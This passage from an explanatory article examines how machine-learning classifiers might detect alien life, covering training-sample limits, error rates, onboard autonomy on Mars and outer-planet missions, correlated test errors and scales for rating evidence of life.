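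Alien life could be in the same position, because its chemistry may not resemble that of life on Earth. A rule that prevents false alarms could therefore also reject the discovery a mission was sent to make. That discovery is lost if the software discards samples it labels "unknown", but the same score helps to find it if the software measures those samples again and sends their data to Earth ahead of other data. Genilotti and colleagues intend their novelty scores for this second use.

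### What a thousand samples can fix

Scharf and Michael Wong lead a project that may test some of these ideas. Carnegie Science's *Teaching A.I. to Detect Life* describes a five-year, $5 million NASA grant to use several laboratory techniques to profile at least 1,000 samples, including meteorites, fossils and living organisms. Partners such as Johns Hopkins, Purdue and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center will contribute instruments and expertise. The team will then train models on the results, recommend instruments for future missions, and try to make the samples and data openly available.

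More samples could correct the imbalance between categories in the group's earlier work and narrow the uncertainty about error rates. With no false positives among 77 lifeless samples, the true rate could still be almost 4%. With none among 500 new lifeless samples, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. A larger collection would also let the team test an "unknown" option by leaving every sample of one kind, such as coal, out of training and counting how often the program labels those samples "unknown".

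Testing the same samples with several techniques may matter as much as the number of samples, because it would show whether two techniques tend to make mistakes on the same material. If they do, agreement between them is weak evidence.

However, an error rate of 0.6% would apply only to the kinds of material in the collection. All the living samples will still come from Earth, and the lifeless ones can include only what researchers can make in a laboratory or obtain from space. In *Life and AI at NASA*, an ethnographic study at Goddard, Ostrowska (2026) calls such training sets "libraries of knowns". She found that scientists choose field sites on Earth partly for their accessibility or symbolic value, which skews the data. A thousand samples from popular sites would repeat some information.

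The training data must also suit the instrument used on the mission. In *Science Autonomy using Machine Learning for Astrobiology*, Da Poian, Theiling and colleagues (2025) report some progress in training models on plentiful data from commercial and flight-like instruments, then adapting them to the scarcer data from a mission instrument. They also found that archived mission data often lacks details that machine learning needs, because teams adjust their procedures after designing the archive.

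### What software decides on other worlds

Adami doesn't want astrobiologists to give up AI, but he told Smith that "you need an independent way of checking their work" and that "[t]here needs to be a human in the loop." He gave the example of a sensor on a Mars rover that has to judge signs of life on the spot, without a human involved.

No rover on Mars does this today. Curiosity and Perseverance can choose targets for their lasers using software that ranks rocks by features such as size, shape and brightness, according to the *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025). Perseverance can also navigate without specific directions from Earth. Its most advanced scientific software, described in JPL's *Here's How AI Is Changing NASA's Mars Rover Science* (2024), controls an X-ray instrument called PIXL. PIXL scans an area the size of a postage stamp and stops to collect more data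 when the software detects certain minerals. Scientists still decide when to drill a sample, and dozens of people plan each day's commands.

Human review is easiest for Mars missions, because a signal takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and the rovers are in contact every day. Rocks that have been there for billions of years will still be there the next day, so there is time for a person to check a result before the rover moves on.

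Software may have to do more on missions farther from Earth because signals take longer to reach them. Ostrowska puts the signal time to Saturn's moon Titan at 70 to 90 minutes. For a possible lander on Jupiter's moon Europa, *AI Space Cortex* (2025) presents a system that would choose where to dig, collect the sample and deliver it to the instruments. It would not interpret the sample. The system has been demonstrated on a test lander on Earth.

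Kim, Warner and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Science Operations in Deep Space Missions Using Offline Belief State Planning*, simulated software that would decide whether samples collected by the Enceladus Orbilander contain life. The Orbilander is a mission concept for Saturn's moon Enceladus, where the craft would catch ice from the moon's plumes and examine it with six instruments. After each measurement, the software updates its estimate of the probability that the sample contains life. It then runs another instrument, collects more ice, or ends the process by declaring the sample "biotic" or "abiotic".

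In the main test, where ice collected slowly, the best policy had a false positive rate of 32% and missed 32% of living samples. The mission's baseline plan had rates of 69% and 72%. A coin toss would give 50% for both, so the simulation may have counted samples as errors when the baseline never reached a decision on them. Even with the best policy, a "biotic" verdict would only about double the odds of life (68% ÷ 32% ≈ 2.1). When ice collected faster, the best policy's rates fell to 19% and 13%, and a "biotic" verdict would multiply the odds by nearly five.

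These rates depend on the researchers' assumptions about what living and lifeless samples from Enceladus would look like, since no one has measured either kind. The software differs greatly from the Avida network because it follows a table of decisions that engineers could inspect before launch. But like that network, it has only two possible final answers, "biotic" and "abiotic".

The spacecraft could run its instruments, store the results and let people on Earth decide whether it has found life, which they can take months to do. It may still have to decide quickly what to measure next, since Kim and colleagues point out that some signs of life, such as cell membranes, can break down within hours or days of sampling.

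Da Poian and colleagues expect this division of labour to last, with humans remaining responsible for the final interpretation of a biosignature. They want onboard tools to explain their results and include checks for false positives. Scharf imagines a more ambitious future mission, in which an AI acts as the on-site expert, pursues its own follow-up questions and recognises life "on our behalf". Ostrowska found that the tools she studied at Goddard were still at an early stage, so the risk from such autonomy applies to missions that engineers have yet to design. The more immediate risk is that software will choose the wrong samples or send the wrong data, leaving human reviewers with little to assess.

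### What an independent check requires

A person can check a classifier's score only by seeing the data behind it, and some kinds of data are easier to check than others. Anyone who knew the Avida instructions could see that a string without the letter x can't divide, and anyone can see that a few coloured dots are not a spaniel. But to check a table of 8,149 signal strengths, a chemist would have to identify the compounds behind the signals or test the sample in another way.

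*Laser-based mass spectrometry for the detection of signatures of life* (Riedo, Gruchola and colleagues, 2026) lists six kinds of evidence for life that a team of Mars scientists has highlighted: organic molecules, isotope ratios, microscopic structures, larger structures, fine-scale chemistry and minerals.

Measuring sulphur isotopes as a second kind of evidence can help guard against false detections. Some microbes change the ratio of sulphur isotopes by up to 70 parts per thousand, while non-living processes change it by at most about 20. Riedo and colleagues' laboratory instrument can measure the ratio to within two or three parts per thousand, though no instrument has yet demonstrated this precision in space. If a classifier mislabelled a lifeless mixture of organic molecules as biological, there would be no particular reason to expect the mixture to have an extreme sulphur isotope ratio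 as well.

A second test helps much less if the same thing can mislead both tests. Suppose each test wrongly reports life in 5% of lifeless samples. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 0.25% of those samples. If one unusual kind of chemistry causes all the errors in both, the figure stays at 5%. Kim and colleagues' model treats several signs, including a high assembly index and a wide range of amino acids, as unrelated once it is known whether the sample contains life. A rich but lifeless organic mixture could produce both signs, and the model would then count them as separate pieces of evidence even though they have the same cause.

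### Where an AI verdict sits on the scales of evidence

Astrobiologists have proposed formal scales to keep early hints from passing for discoveries. The best known is the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale, from Green, Hoehler and colleagues (2021), in *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth*. Its seven levels are, in short:

1. Scientists detect a possible sign of life.
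2. They rule out contamination.
3. They show that life could produce the signal in that environment.
4. They rule out the known non-living sources there.
5. They find a second, independent sign of life.
6. Further observations rule out other explanations that scientists have since proposed.
7. Independent observations confirm behaviour that life there should show.

Gizmodo gives methane on Mars and phosphine on Venus as examples of level-one claims. A classifier's "life" result would also start at level one, even with 99.9% confidence, because each higher level requires a different kind of evidence. A second classifier's result from the same spectrum would not count as the independent sign required at level five.

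Level four would be especially difficult because chemists have to know what they are trying to explain before they can rule out non-living sources. They can list reactions that make phosphine, but not reactions that make an unidentified pattern in thousands of numbers. An "unknown" result would not even reach level one, although it might be the first result that unfamiliar life produces.

Human scientists with good instruments may also be unable to move past the lower levels. Perseverance has found organic carbon on a Martian rock that could come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and only samples returned to Earth can settle the question, according to Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*. Even a clearer result might not confirm life. Scharf (2025), in *The Opportunities From Machine Learning Applications in Astrobiology*, would call the discovery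 of abundant, highly complex organic molecules very strong evidence of life, but not full confirmation unless researchers could also plausibly explain how the molecules arose.

A National Academies review concluded that it would be hard to get all researchers to adopt any one scale for rating evidence of life, but found a set of five questions clear and valuable. The questions are whether the signal is real, whether researchers have identified it properly, whether something non-living could make it, whether life would be likely to make it in that environment, and whether independent evidence supports the explanation. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) applies them to a distant planet and finds the case for life there inadequate. The paper recommends using the questions as guides, not fixed rules.

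The second question is the first to pose a serious problem for an AI verdict, because chemists have not yet identified the compounds that produce the signals that most affect the Carnegie classifier's results.
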